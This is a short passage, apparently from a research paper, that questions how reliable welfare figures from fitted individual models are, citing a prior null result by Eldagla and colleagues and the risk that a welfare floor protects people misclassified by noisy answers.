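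These welfare figures come from the fitted weights, so they are only as reliable as the individual models. Eldagla and colleagues' null result on the same dataset is a reason to doubt those models, although the two studies used different features, and the new features may capture differences that the old ones missed. If they don't, some of the people whom the welfare floor protects may be in the harmed group only because a few noisy answers gave them unusual weights, and everyone else would be made worse off to protect them from a harm that doesn't exist.
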